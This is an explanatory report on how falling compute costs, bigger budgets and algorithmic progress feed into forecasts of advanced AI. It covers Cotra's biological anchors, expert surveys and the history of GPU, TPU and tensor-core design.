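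The researchers first removed improvements from a small modern Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older LSTM design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

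Larger gains appeared when they varied the scale of training. After subtracting the minimum loss, they fitted a scaling law to each method. Suppose the old method's loss falls as C^(−a), where C is compute, and the new method's as C^(−b). To match the old method, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(a/b). It therefore cuts the compute needed by a factor f, where

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If the old and new methods have the same scaling exponent, the new method gives the same gain at every scale. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers had a large effect on the exponent, but the other improvements to the Transformer since 2017 had almost none. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023, the gain from the switch was about 350-fold.

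The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to the balance between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little data for large models, which wasted little compute at the scales they tested but more as compute budgets rose. The 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, improved compute efficiency about 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets.

The paper's total is 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.5 times larger, and better data or many small innovations might explain the difference. Epoch AI's estimate may also be too high. The paper cites Whitfill's argument that models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute, and that correcting for this could reduce measured progress about tenfold.

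A developer still training at 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Better algorithms help more at larger scales, so cheaper hardware deserves some credit for their gains because it helped make larger training runs affordable. That extra credit is small, because developers got most of their additional computing since 2020 by spending more.

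It also makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. One example is a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. For the same models and budgets, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold.

The totals rest on a long extrapolation and are sensitive to the measured exponent for LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and comparable effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

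Compute also affects which algorithms researchers discover. A method that works well at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so a laboratory that can afford only small experiments may discard it. The error in Kaplan and colleagues' advice may be an example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post on large language models (LLMs), suggests that the error went uncorrected until 2022 partly because it did little harm at first and partly because exposing it took a series of very expensive training runs. Cheaper hardware lets researchers run such experiments sooner, so some software progress would have come later without it, though nobody has a good measure of how much.

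### Counting one gain twice

The post's author, who has no experience of training language models, is suspicious of how closely three estimates of algorithmic progress agree. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3-fold. But Epoch AI and Amodei were estimating training efficiency, while Gundlach and colleagues were estimating the cost of running a model. The post attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a small model is trained to copy a large one. If that is right, small models of a given quality have become cheap to run because developers first paid for large ones.

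The post argues that Amodei's figure probably counts some hardware progress as algorithmic. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then get the rate back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. A forecaster who assumes that all the chips run at 60% has already counted that gain, so multiplying by another 1.5 for better algorithms would count it twice.

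Both the hardware and the software totals may also include the same gain from shorter number formats. A new chip may handle 8-bit numbers very quickly, but engineers have to adapt the training method before a model can use them without losing accuracy. Gains of this kind run out, since no chip can run above its peak speed and no number can be shorter than one bit.

Amodei may well know of improvements that his company hasn't published, and the post acknowledges that he knows far more than its author about training these models. The post estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. The estimate excludes better training data, which the post describes as important but hard to quantify in general.

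As a check, the post compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. On a log scale, hardware would then account for 28% of the saving. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, and the others are guesses that show how the factors could multiply to 600.

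The table combines Epoch AI's growth rates for spending and cheaper computing with three estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms. Each share is the logarithm of one factor divided by the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the algorithm estimate | Yearly gain | Share from spending | Share from cheaper computing | Share from algorithms | Cheaper computing's share if spending is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
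| Epoch AI | 2.8× | 47% | 13% | 39% | 26% |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 53% | 15% | 32% | 32% |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3× | 67% | 19% | 14% | 58% |

The shares are rough because the estimates cover different years and the lowest excludes data, but cheaper computing provides between 13% and 19% of the growth in effective compute in every row. The dispute over algorithms matters much more if spending levels off, because cheaper hardware would then supply between a quarter and more than half of the remaining growth. That range assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which they might not if their progress depends on scale.

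### Trading hardware for software

All these calculations treat hardware and software as substitutes. AI Impacts describes this relationship with a graph that has the level of hardware on one axis and the level of software on the other. Each curve joins the combinations that give equal performance. At any time, the best available hardware and software mark the corner of a rectangle that contains every combination people could use. As technology improves, the rectangle expands, and AI reaches a new level of performance when the corner touches the next curve.

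Under the effective compute formula, the curves become straight lines on logarithmic axes.

AI Impacts found the general model plausible but listed several ways it could fail. Software may not have a single measurable level. The experiments with Transformers support this worry, because switching from LSTMs helped far more at large scales than at small ones. Performance also depends on training data, which the graph doesn't show, and different tasks may have curves of different shapes. Some combinations of hardware and software may not be usable, because programmers usually have to design software for the hardware it will run on. The model is therefore most reliable for small changes, and becomes less reliable the further forecasters extend it from combinations that people have tried.

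One direct test of hardware's contribution would be to have modern researchers work on 1980s computers, or use only 1980s methods on modern computers. AI Impacts guessed that each project would take about 2,000 hours. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a limited version of the second experiment, in which a design available in 2012 was trained on recent data.

### Older estimates

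Before language models dominated AI, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected evidence on progress in logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Where possible, she estimated how much faster hardware alone improves a program, subtracted that from the total improvement, and attributed the rest to software.

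Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one rank a year over three. In both games, the data were noisy but consistent with hardware providing around half the improvement. Hardware's share looked similar in physics simulations. The record for the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose 10,000-fold, but Grace couldn't tell how much of the growth in digits was due to hardware.

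Overall, she found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware provided between half and two-thirds of the combined improvement. That is higher than most of the figures in the table's last column, though the comparison is loose because she did not separate cheaper machines from bigger budgets. Her sample probably overstates software's share, because people tend to build benchmarks and write reports about problems where algorithms are improving quickly. Some of her cases, including the physics simulations, came from sources that had picked them because of such improvement.

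In surveys, AI researchers attribute more of the progress to hardware. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked respondents to suppose that the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold over a period in which it really fell 20-fold, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median respondent expected 60% less progress in AI. The median answers for other changes were 50% less progress if algorithms had improved half as much, 50% if half as much effort had gone into training data, 35% with half the funding, and 25% with half the researcher effort.

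These percentages can't be shares of progress, because they add up to 220%. The scenarios also differ in size, since the hardware scenario cuts the computing a dollar buys to a quarter by the end of the period, while the funding scenario only halves the money.

The 60% is surprisingly high for another reason. If cheaper hardware were the only cause of AI progress, and progress rose with the logarithm of computing per dollar, a 5-fold fall in cost would deliver 54% of the progress of a 20-fold fall, a loss of 46%. An answer of 60% makes sense if respondents thought that cheaper hardware also drives progress in algorithms, or that some advances need a minimum amount of computing. Or they may have misread the question.

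There is some evidence that they did. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked about the same five inputs in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents again thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, but they now put algorithms among the least important inputs, along with researcher effort. Many answered exactly 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues took as a sign of possible confusion. They also noted that the estimates were fairly even across the five inputs, which counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

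## How does a cost curve become a date for advanced AI?

Forecasters turn the falling cost of computing into a date by guessing how much computation advanced AI will take, then working out when somebody could afford that much. Most of the uncertainty comes from that guess, because nobody can make it reliably. Hardware prices have little effect on the date while developers keep multiplying their budgets, but a large effect once they stop.

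### The calculation

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* divides the problem into how much computation a system requires and how much its developers can afford. A forecaster starts with the requirement, which is the number of operations it would take to train the system with the methods of some base year. Three projections follow: how many operations a dollar will buy, how much anyone will spend on a single training run, and how much computation better algorithms will save. Their product is the effective compute available each year, and the forecast date is the first year in which it reaches the requirement. If each factor grows at a constant rate, the wait is

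years = log(required increase) ÷ [log(s) + log(h) + log(a)]

Here s, h and a are the yearly growth factors for spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI needs 200 times the computation of today's largest training run, and assumes algorithms don't improve, so that log(a) is zero. The table shows how long the wait would be at two rates of hardware progress. The faster rate, 49% a year, is Epoch AI's figure for AI chips. The 3.5-fold growth in spending is Epoch AI's estimate for training costs.

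| Spending on the largest run | Price-performance grows 49% a year | Price-performance grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year for two years, then stays flat | 7 years | 15 years |
| Stays flat | 13 years | 29 years |

If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, the slower hardware trend delays the date by only six months, but it has a larger effect on cost. If today's largest run costs $1 billion, the run that meets the requirement costs about $56 billion with fast hardware progress and $102 billion with slow progress. If spending stays flat, the slower trend delays the date by 16 years.

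The cost curve matters most when budgets are close to their limit, or when advanced AI needs so much compute that budgets will reach their limit before they can cover it.

### Matching the speed of the brain

Early forecasters based the computing requirement for advanced AI on the brain because it is the only undisputed example of general intelligence. They estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and asked when a computer that fast would become affordable.

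The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with machine-vision programs that do similar work, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, gives his estimate as 10¹³ operations per second. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶, using Moravec's comparison and others based on hearing and part of the cerebellum. If hardware improves by 49% a year, it takes about 17 years to make up this thousandfold difference.

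Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to count the connections between neurons. A footnote to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 signals a second, which gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. One commenter thought a realistic signalling rate was below 10 a second, which would bring the total under 10¹⁵. Estimates based on physically simulating the brain can be much higher, depending on how much detail the simulation includes. *On AI and Compute* favours the lower figures because forecasters want to know how much useful computation the brain does, and much of the physical detail may contribute nothing to it.

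In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's speed by 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second by about 2020.

The computing power Moravec forecast arrived earlier than he expected. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second soon after 2000, and the $270 AMD graphics card from 2023 reaches 2.1 × 10¹³. Kurzweil's forecast has not yet been met, since that card provides about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, less than a hundredth of what he expected by 2020. The average $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought only slightly more, counting 16-bit operations. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the remaining gap would take about 12 years to close.

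But human-level AI did not appear when supercomputers reached Moravec's figure. A computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what the brain has learned, which takes far more computation than a second of thinking. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, the Colossus 2 data centre is as fast as more than 100,000 brains, yet developers still spend months training a model.

Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed milestones that count the computation a brain does while learning. One is 18 years of brain activity, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed. Another is 300 years, or about 10²⁶ operations, because a person would need roughly that long to play as many games of Go as the program AlphaGo Zero played in training. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The largest training runs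 now use about 10,000 times as many, around 10²⁷, and have passed both milestones. The first systems to pass them were much better than GPT-3 but could not do everything an adult can.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the most detailed forecast of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her main approach assumes that such a system would need to run at about the speed of the brain, and then calculates what it would cost to train:

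training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", meaning a second of activity at human speed. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the model would need 10¹⁶, because AI designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and she expected that 0.1 to 10 runs per second would be enough. This gave her a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, centred near 3 × 10¹⁴.

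The number of training examples is K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K is a constant. She set α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 10¹³ examples.

H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds a model must act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run research projects might have to wait months. H was her largest source of uncertainty. Multiplying the central values gives 10²⁹ × H operations, and her full distributions are centred about ten times higher.

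She treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses and added three based on other biological quantities. The table gives her estimated probability that each hypothesis describes the cheapest route available with 2020 methods.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the requirement | Approximate centre, in operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation up to age 32, multiplied by about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
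| Short horizon | Brain-speed model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after a year or more | A little above short horizon | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-speed model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-speed model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
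| Evolution | All computation by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | Higher still | 10% |

Cotra based the evolution figure on nematodes, worms so numerous that she treated them as the average ancestor. Her estimate of 10²¹ animals, each performing 10⁴ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations. She thought this much computation would probably be enough to train advanced AI. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft at a professional level, took about 10²³ operations to train, less than her estimate for one second of evolution.

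She also ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷. AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million, so if a little more computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis.

### From requirements to 2052

For the supply side, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and that this number would double every 2.5 years and eventually level off at 10²⁴. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* later reported a similar doubling time.

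She also estimated hardware progress from its components, which the forum post *Transformative AI and Compute* lists. Over about 20 years, better transistors would give a factor of 3, and chips designed for AI a factor of 6. Slower progress would let manufacturers spread their research costs over more years of sales (a factor of 2) and accept lower prices (another 2). Larger production runs and further specialisation would together add another factor of 2. Multiplied together, these give a 144-fold gain, somewhat less than the 256-fold gain from doubling every 2.5 years. Three of the five factors make chips cheaper rather than faster, so hardware costs could keep falling for a while after chips stopped improving.

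Her spending forecast started at $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025. Leading companies then held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, were worth about ten times as much, and could perhaps borrow half their value. She concluded that by 2040 one of them might pay $100 billion for the computing in a final training run, so spending would double every two years or a little more slowly. She used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to estimate an eventual ceiling of about 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

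She expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a total saving of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

On these assumptions, a dollar in 2040 buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10³⁰. If better algorithms halve the requirement every three years from 2025, that spending is equivalent to 32 times as many operations, or about 8 × 10³¹. This is enough for the central estimate of the short-horizon hypothesis, but several hundred times too little for that of the medium-horizon one. Cotra repeated this comparison for each year, and her probability of transformative AI by that year was the share of her requirement distribution that developers could afford. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

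### How the inputs fared

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that AI would be transformative once it could automate most AI research, since it could then speed up progress towards systems that automate the rest of science. Such a system could be smaller and might need only short-horizon training, and this lower requirement for training compute accounted for most of the revision.

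She also raised her estimate of how much computing a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Hadshar gives the reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The original figure was based on an older Nvidia chip, whose successor was two to three times as powerful. It was also based on rental prices, though large companies paid a half to a third as much, and on chips running at a third of their peak speed, when developers were getting about half. Together these corrections account for roughly the 9.5-fold increase. At the assumed rate of hardware progress, an increase that large would take eight years. It brings forward the date when the required computing becomes affordable by only about two and a half years, because spending is also growing and algorithms are also improving.

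Hadshar's post, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, also shows how much the answer depends on the forecaster. In a 2022 tournament, about 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) answered questions close to Cotra's inputs. Their median forecasts were that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and that spending would double every 8.4 years, compared with her 2.5. With these inputs, the chance that developers could afford the required computation by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved to about 2090. Slower spending growth caused more of the change than any other input.

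Training spending was also the input the superforecasters got most wrong. Their forecast of $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 was already too low in 2023. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years, which is growth of under 9% a year, but training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the 2090 date anyway. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, while the model produced about 35% from their inputs.

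Cotra's own largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Crox's figure was 200%. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her forecast.

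Compounding makes this a large error. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to 10³⁵, near the medium-horizon hypothesis, takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithms alone brings the 22 years down to 13, while correcting only physical compute brings it down to 18. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she also expected growth in spending to slow.)

Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system because researchers can't optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have raised the rate instead, because progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements. That seems plausible, but the 200% figure is not settled.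 Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold a year, and the lowest, which excludes gains from better data, equals Cotra's assumption.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on how much computation advanced AI would require, and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and spending. She acknowledged this, and called her hardware forecast the one most likely to be "knowably mistaken". That forecast held up better than her algorithm forecast, on which she had spent the least time.

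### When hardware progress depends on investment

In Cotra's model, hardware improves at a set rate regardless of investment. In Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023), progress in both chips and algorithms depends on research. More investment funds more research, and AI systems add to the research effort once they can do some of the work, so better AI speeds up the development of the next system.

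AI's effect on hardware prices depends on the return to chip research. Suppose that each doubling of all the chip research ever done brings five doublings of price-performance. If cumulative research grows by about 8% a year, price-performance grows 49% a year. If AI raises the growth of cumulative research to 16% a year, price-performance more than doubles every year.

In this model, cheaper chips allow larger training runs and let developers run more copies of existing AI systems as researchers. New chips take time to design and manufacture, but a better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's median date was 2043, and it became 2030 when Crox substituted Epoch AI's growth rates.

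The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives hardware a smaller role in the model it published at the end of 2025. Its forecasters choose a path for the growth of compute, and the model doesn't include AI speeding up chip research. More compute and better software let AI complete longer programming tasks, until it can replace the programmers at an AI company. Software progress then accelerates, but the compute available for experiments limits how fast. A forecaster who expects chips to get cheaper more slowly can change the date only by lowering the compute path.

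### Does the brain say anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the number of operations a brain uses is a poor guide to the number a computer needs. That number also depends on the method, which researchers will change. Nobody could build an aeroplane at a reasonable price in 1900, but many people could by 1920. A forecaster who extrapolated the resources available for flight would have missed the change in method that made this possible.

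He also thought this uncertainty favoured earlier dates. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce advanced AI, researchers would have decades to find better ones. He therefore expected AI to come sooner than Cotra's median, either because existing methods worked quickly or because new ones replaced them.

According to Astral Codex Ten, he was probably right about the date, but the new paradigm hasn't appeared. AI has improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. Removing the stranger anchors, and leaving only a brain-sized model trained over hours or days, barely changes her forecast because the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel out. This could be luck, and it doesn't show that the middle hypothesis is correct.

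The Chinchilla correction let developers get better models from the same computation by using more data. Cotra treated it as a reason for later dates, because a brain-sized model would now need more data than she had assumed. Commenters on her update found it odd that more efficient training should delay AI. It does so in her forecast only because she bases the model's size on the brain. But a brain can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with more data. A smaller model trained on more data might therefore do as well as a brain-sized one. Another commenter replied that larger models learn faster from new experience, which may be the more important part of intelligence.

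Holden Karnofsky, who then headed the foundation where Cotra worked, defended the method for a different reason. He valued it for the limits it sets, as the title of his *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests. In an earlier summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he argued that developers would probably reach some of the more extreme computing requirements this century. Someone who doubts that AI can match the brain's efficiency might still accept that rerunning evolution would be enough to produce advanced AI.

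The upper limit depends heavily on hardware getting cheaper. If price-performance reaches Cotra's ceiling by 2100, and the largest economy has grown 3% a year and spends 1% of its GDP on a training run, that run gets about 2 × 10³⁶ operations. With the greatest algorithmic saving she allowed, this is equivalent to 2 × 10⁴¹, just above the evolution requirement. If prices stayed at their 2025 level, the total would be more than a million times smaller. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That complaint is fair for dates late in the century, but it matters much less if AI arrives in the next ten years.

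### When must spending stop growing?

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, growing nearly 11-fold a year. Carey pointed out that computing per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so most of the increase came from larger budgets. He estimated that the trend would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years, even if a project could eventually spend 1% of US GDP. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concluded that costs would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if computing per dollar doubled every two years.

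Ben Garfinkel, Carey's colleague, was more pessimistic. He argued that if recent progress had required such enormous increases in computation, each increase had achieved less than people thought, and progress would slow when budgets stopped growing. *On AI and Compute* replies that nobody can measure AI capability precisely, so the news about computation might instead mean that AI was already more capable than it seemed. The paper also estimates that systems such as AlphaZero were at about the scale of a blackbird's brain, assuming that a brain's computation depends mainly on its number of cortical neurons. It therefore considers modest results unsurprising at that scale and suggests that further increases might achieve more.

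Carey and CSET were right that the early trend couldn't last. Training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, less than half the rate OpenAI reported. But spending is still growing quickly, and the slowdown Garfinkel expected hasn't clearly arrived. His argument still applies to forecasts that extend recent progress into a period of flat budgets.

The largest runs today use about 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms have improved 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold a year since 2020, this is equivalent to 9 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. At current growth rates, developers would reach the centre of the medium-horizon hypothesis in about four to five and a half years, and spending would have grown 190-fold to 900-fold by then. If the largest run costs about $1 billion now, it would then cost $190 billion to $900 billion. Cotra's ceiling, 1% of US GDP, is about $300 billion. At the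 upper end of that cost range, budgets would reach the ceiling before developers reached the centre of the hypothesis, and developers would have to wait for cheaper chips and better algorithms.

### Extrapolating performance instead

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes a doubling every 170 days and estimates that AI will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in four years. Over that period, task length would grow by a factor of about 390. The paper uses month-long tasks because AI that can complete them might begin to speed up AI research substantially.

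With this method, a forecaster doesn't need to know how many operations the brain performs, but still has to choose a threshold. Forecasters disagree less about this threshold. The AI Futures Project put the horizon needed for serious self-improvement at a few weeks to a few months, according to Astral Codex Ten, while Cotra's hypotheses span 14 orders of magnitude. Even so, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by about a year and a half at this doubling rate. Success on month-long test tasks also may not mean that a system can do a month of real research.

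The cost of computing still affects the forecast because, at least in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon would grow more slowly if training compute did. Redwood Research has little confidence in extrapolating for four years, partly because growth in compute will probably start to slow near the end of that period. The time horizon could also start to grow faster than exponentially, which would bring the date forward. A forecaster who uses the 170-day doubling time assumes either that spending will keep growing or that cheaper hardware and better algorithms will make up for a slowdown.

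## How have changes in chip design altered the cost of computing?

Changes in chip design have made AI calculations far cheaper than better manufacturing alone would have, mostly through a series of one-off improvements. Researchers moved from general processors to graphics chips, engineers added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and developers learned to work with numbers that use fewer bits. These improvements came close enough together to look like a faster rate of growth, but that growth will last only while designers keep finding new improvements.

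### Steps and rates

Suppose computing per dollar normally grows 40% a year. If a new design makes chips ten times as cost-effective and growth then returns to 40%, the improvement is a one-off step. A permanent rise in growth to 70% a year is a change of rate. The table compares the two, starting from 1 unit of computing per dollar.

| Years after the change | No change | One-off tenfold step | Growth rises to 70% a year |
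|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 29 | 290 | 200 |
| 20 | 840 | 8,400 | 41,000 |

The step puts buyers about seven years ahead of the old trend, and that lead stays constant. Faster growth takes about 12 years to overtake the step, but its lead then keeps widening.

Mistaking a one-time jump for a lasting change in the growth rate leads to very large errors. In the example, a forecaster who looks only at the first five years sees a 54-fold gain, or about 122% a year. Extending that rate for another ten years would overestimate computing per dollar by a factor of 100.

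Price data alone often can't show which of the two has happened. If designers find an extra doubling every three years, on top of 40% annual growth, total growth averages 76% a year for as long as they succeed. To judge whether that growth will continue, a forecaster has to know where each gain came from and whether designers can repeat it.

### From general processors to graphics chips

A CPU has to run long, varied sequences of instructions quickly. Much of the chip therefore consists of control circuits, which select and schedule instructions, and caches, which store recently used data for quick access. A GPU has many simple cores that carry out the same operation on different data, so more of its transistors can do arithmetic. This suits neural networks, which multiply grids of numbers (matrices), because the many sums involved don't depend on each other.

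Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, an early type of neural network, on a 240-core Nvidia GPU and on the same computer's two-core CPU running highly optimised software. The GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast, with the largest gains on the largest models. For a model with 45 million parameters, it processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day.

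The often-quoted 70-fold speedup is the top of a range. The speedup was only about tenfold for a model made up of many small matrices, and between 5-fold and 15-fold for sparse coding, another learning method. The gain per dollar was smaller than these speedups because the graphics card still needed a computer around it.

The move to GPUs looks like a one-off drop in the cost of computing. Epoch AI found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, close to the 2.32 years in a long-run series for CPUs. Once researchers had switched, computing got cheaper at about the old rate, which CPUs no longer kept up.

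### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It decided to build its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which Google designed and deployed in 15 months.

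The chip's main component is a grid of 256 by 256 circuits, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. The grid performs 65,536 multiplications and as many additions per clock cycle, so at 700 million cycles per second, its peak speed is 92 trillion operations per second.

Reading a number from the chip's memory uses much more energy than multiplying it, so the designers arranged for each number to be used many times after a single read. The model's parameters stay in the grid of circuits while the input data enters from one side and passes from circuit to circuit, with partial sums building up along the way. Engineers call this a systolic design, after the way the heart pumps blood. Because every circuit does the same simple operation on a fixed schedule, control circuitry takes up just 2% of the chip's area.

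Across six of Google's own applications, the TPU was on average about 15 to 30 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel CPU of the same period. It delivered 30 to 80 times the performance per watt.

Part of that advantage depended on how Google used the GPU. GPUs work best on large batches of requests, but people were waiting for answers, so the chips had to respond too quickly to wait for large batches to build up. Under those conditions the K80 was only a little faster than the CPU. Jouppi and colleagues also counted only one of the two chips on each K80 card and switched off a mode that raises its speed, because using it would have meant fitting fewer cards in each server. A whole card in the faster mode had about three times the peak speed they used, which would have cut the TPU's advantage on that measure from 33-fold to 11-fold.

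The first TPU could only run models, so Google continued to buy GPUs for training. The chip therefore caused a sudden drop in the cost of inference but not in the cost of training. Much of this gain could not be repeated, because control circuits already took up only 2% of the chip and later designers had almost no control circuitry left to remove.

### Matrix units and shorter numbers

In 2017, Nvidia added similar circuits, called "tensor cores", to its GPUs. Each one multiplies two matrices and adds a third, starting with 4 × 4 matrices in the first version. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first tensor cores did 64 such pairs of operations per cycle, and that later versions handled larger matrices.

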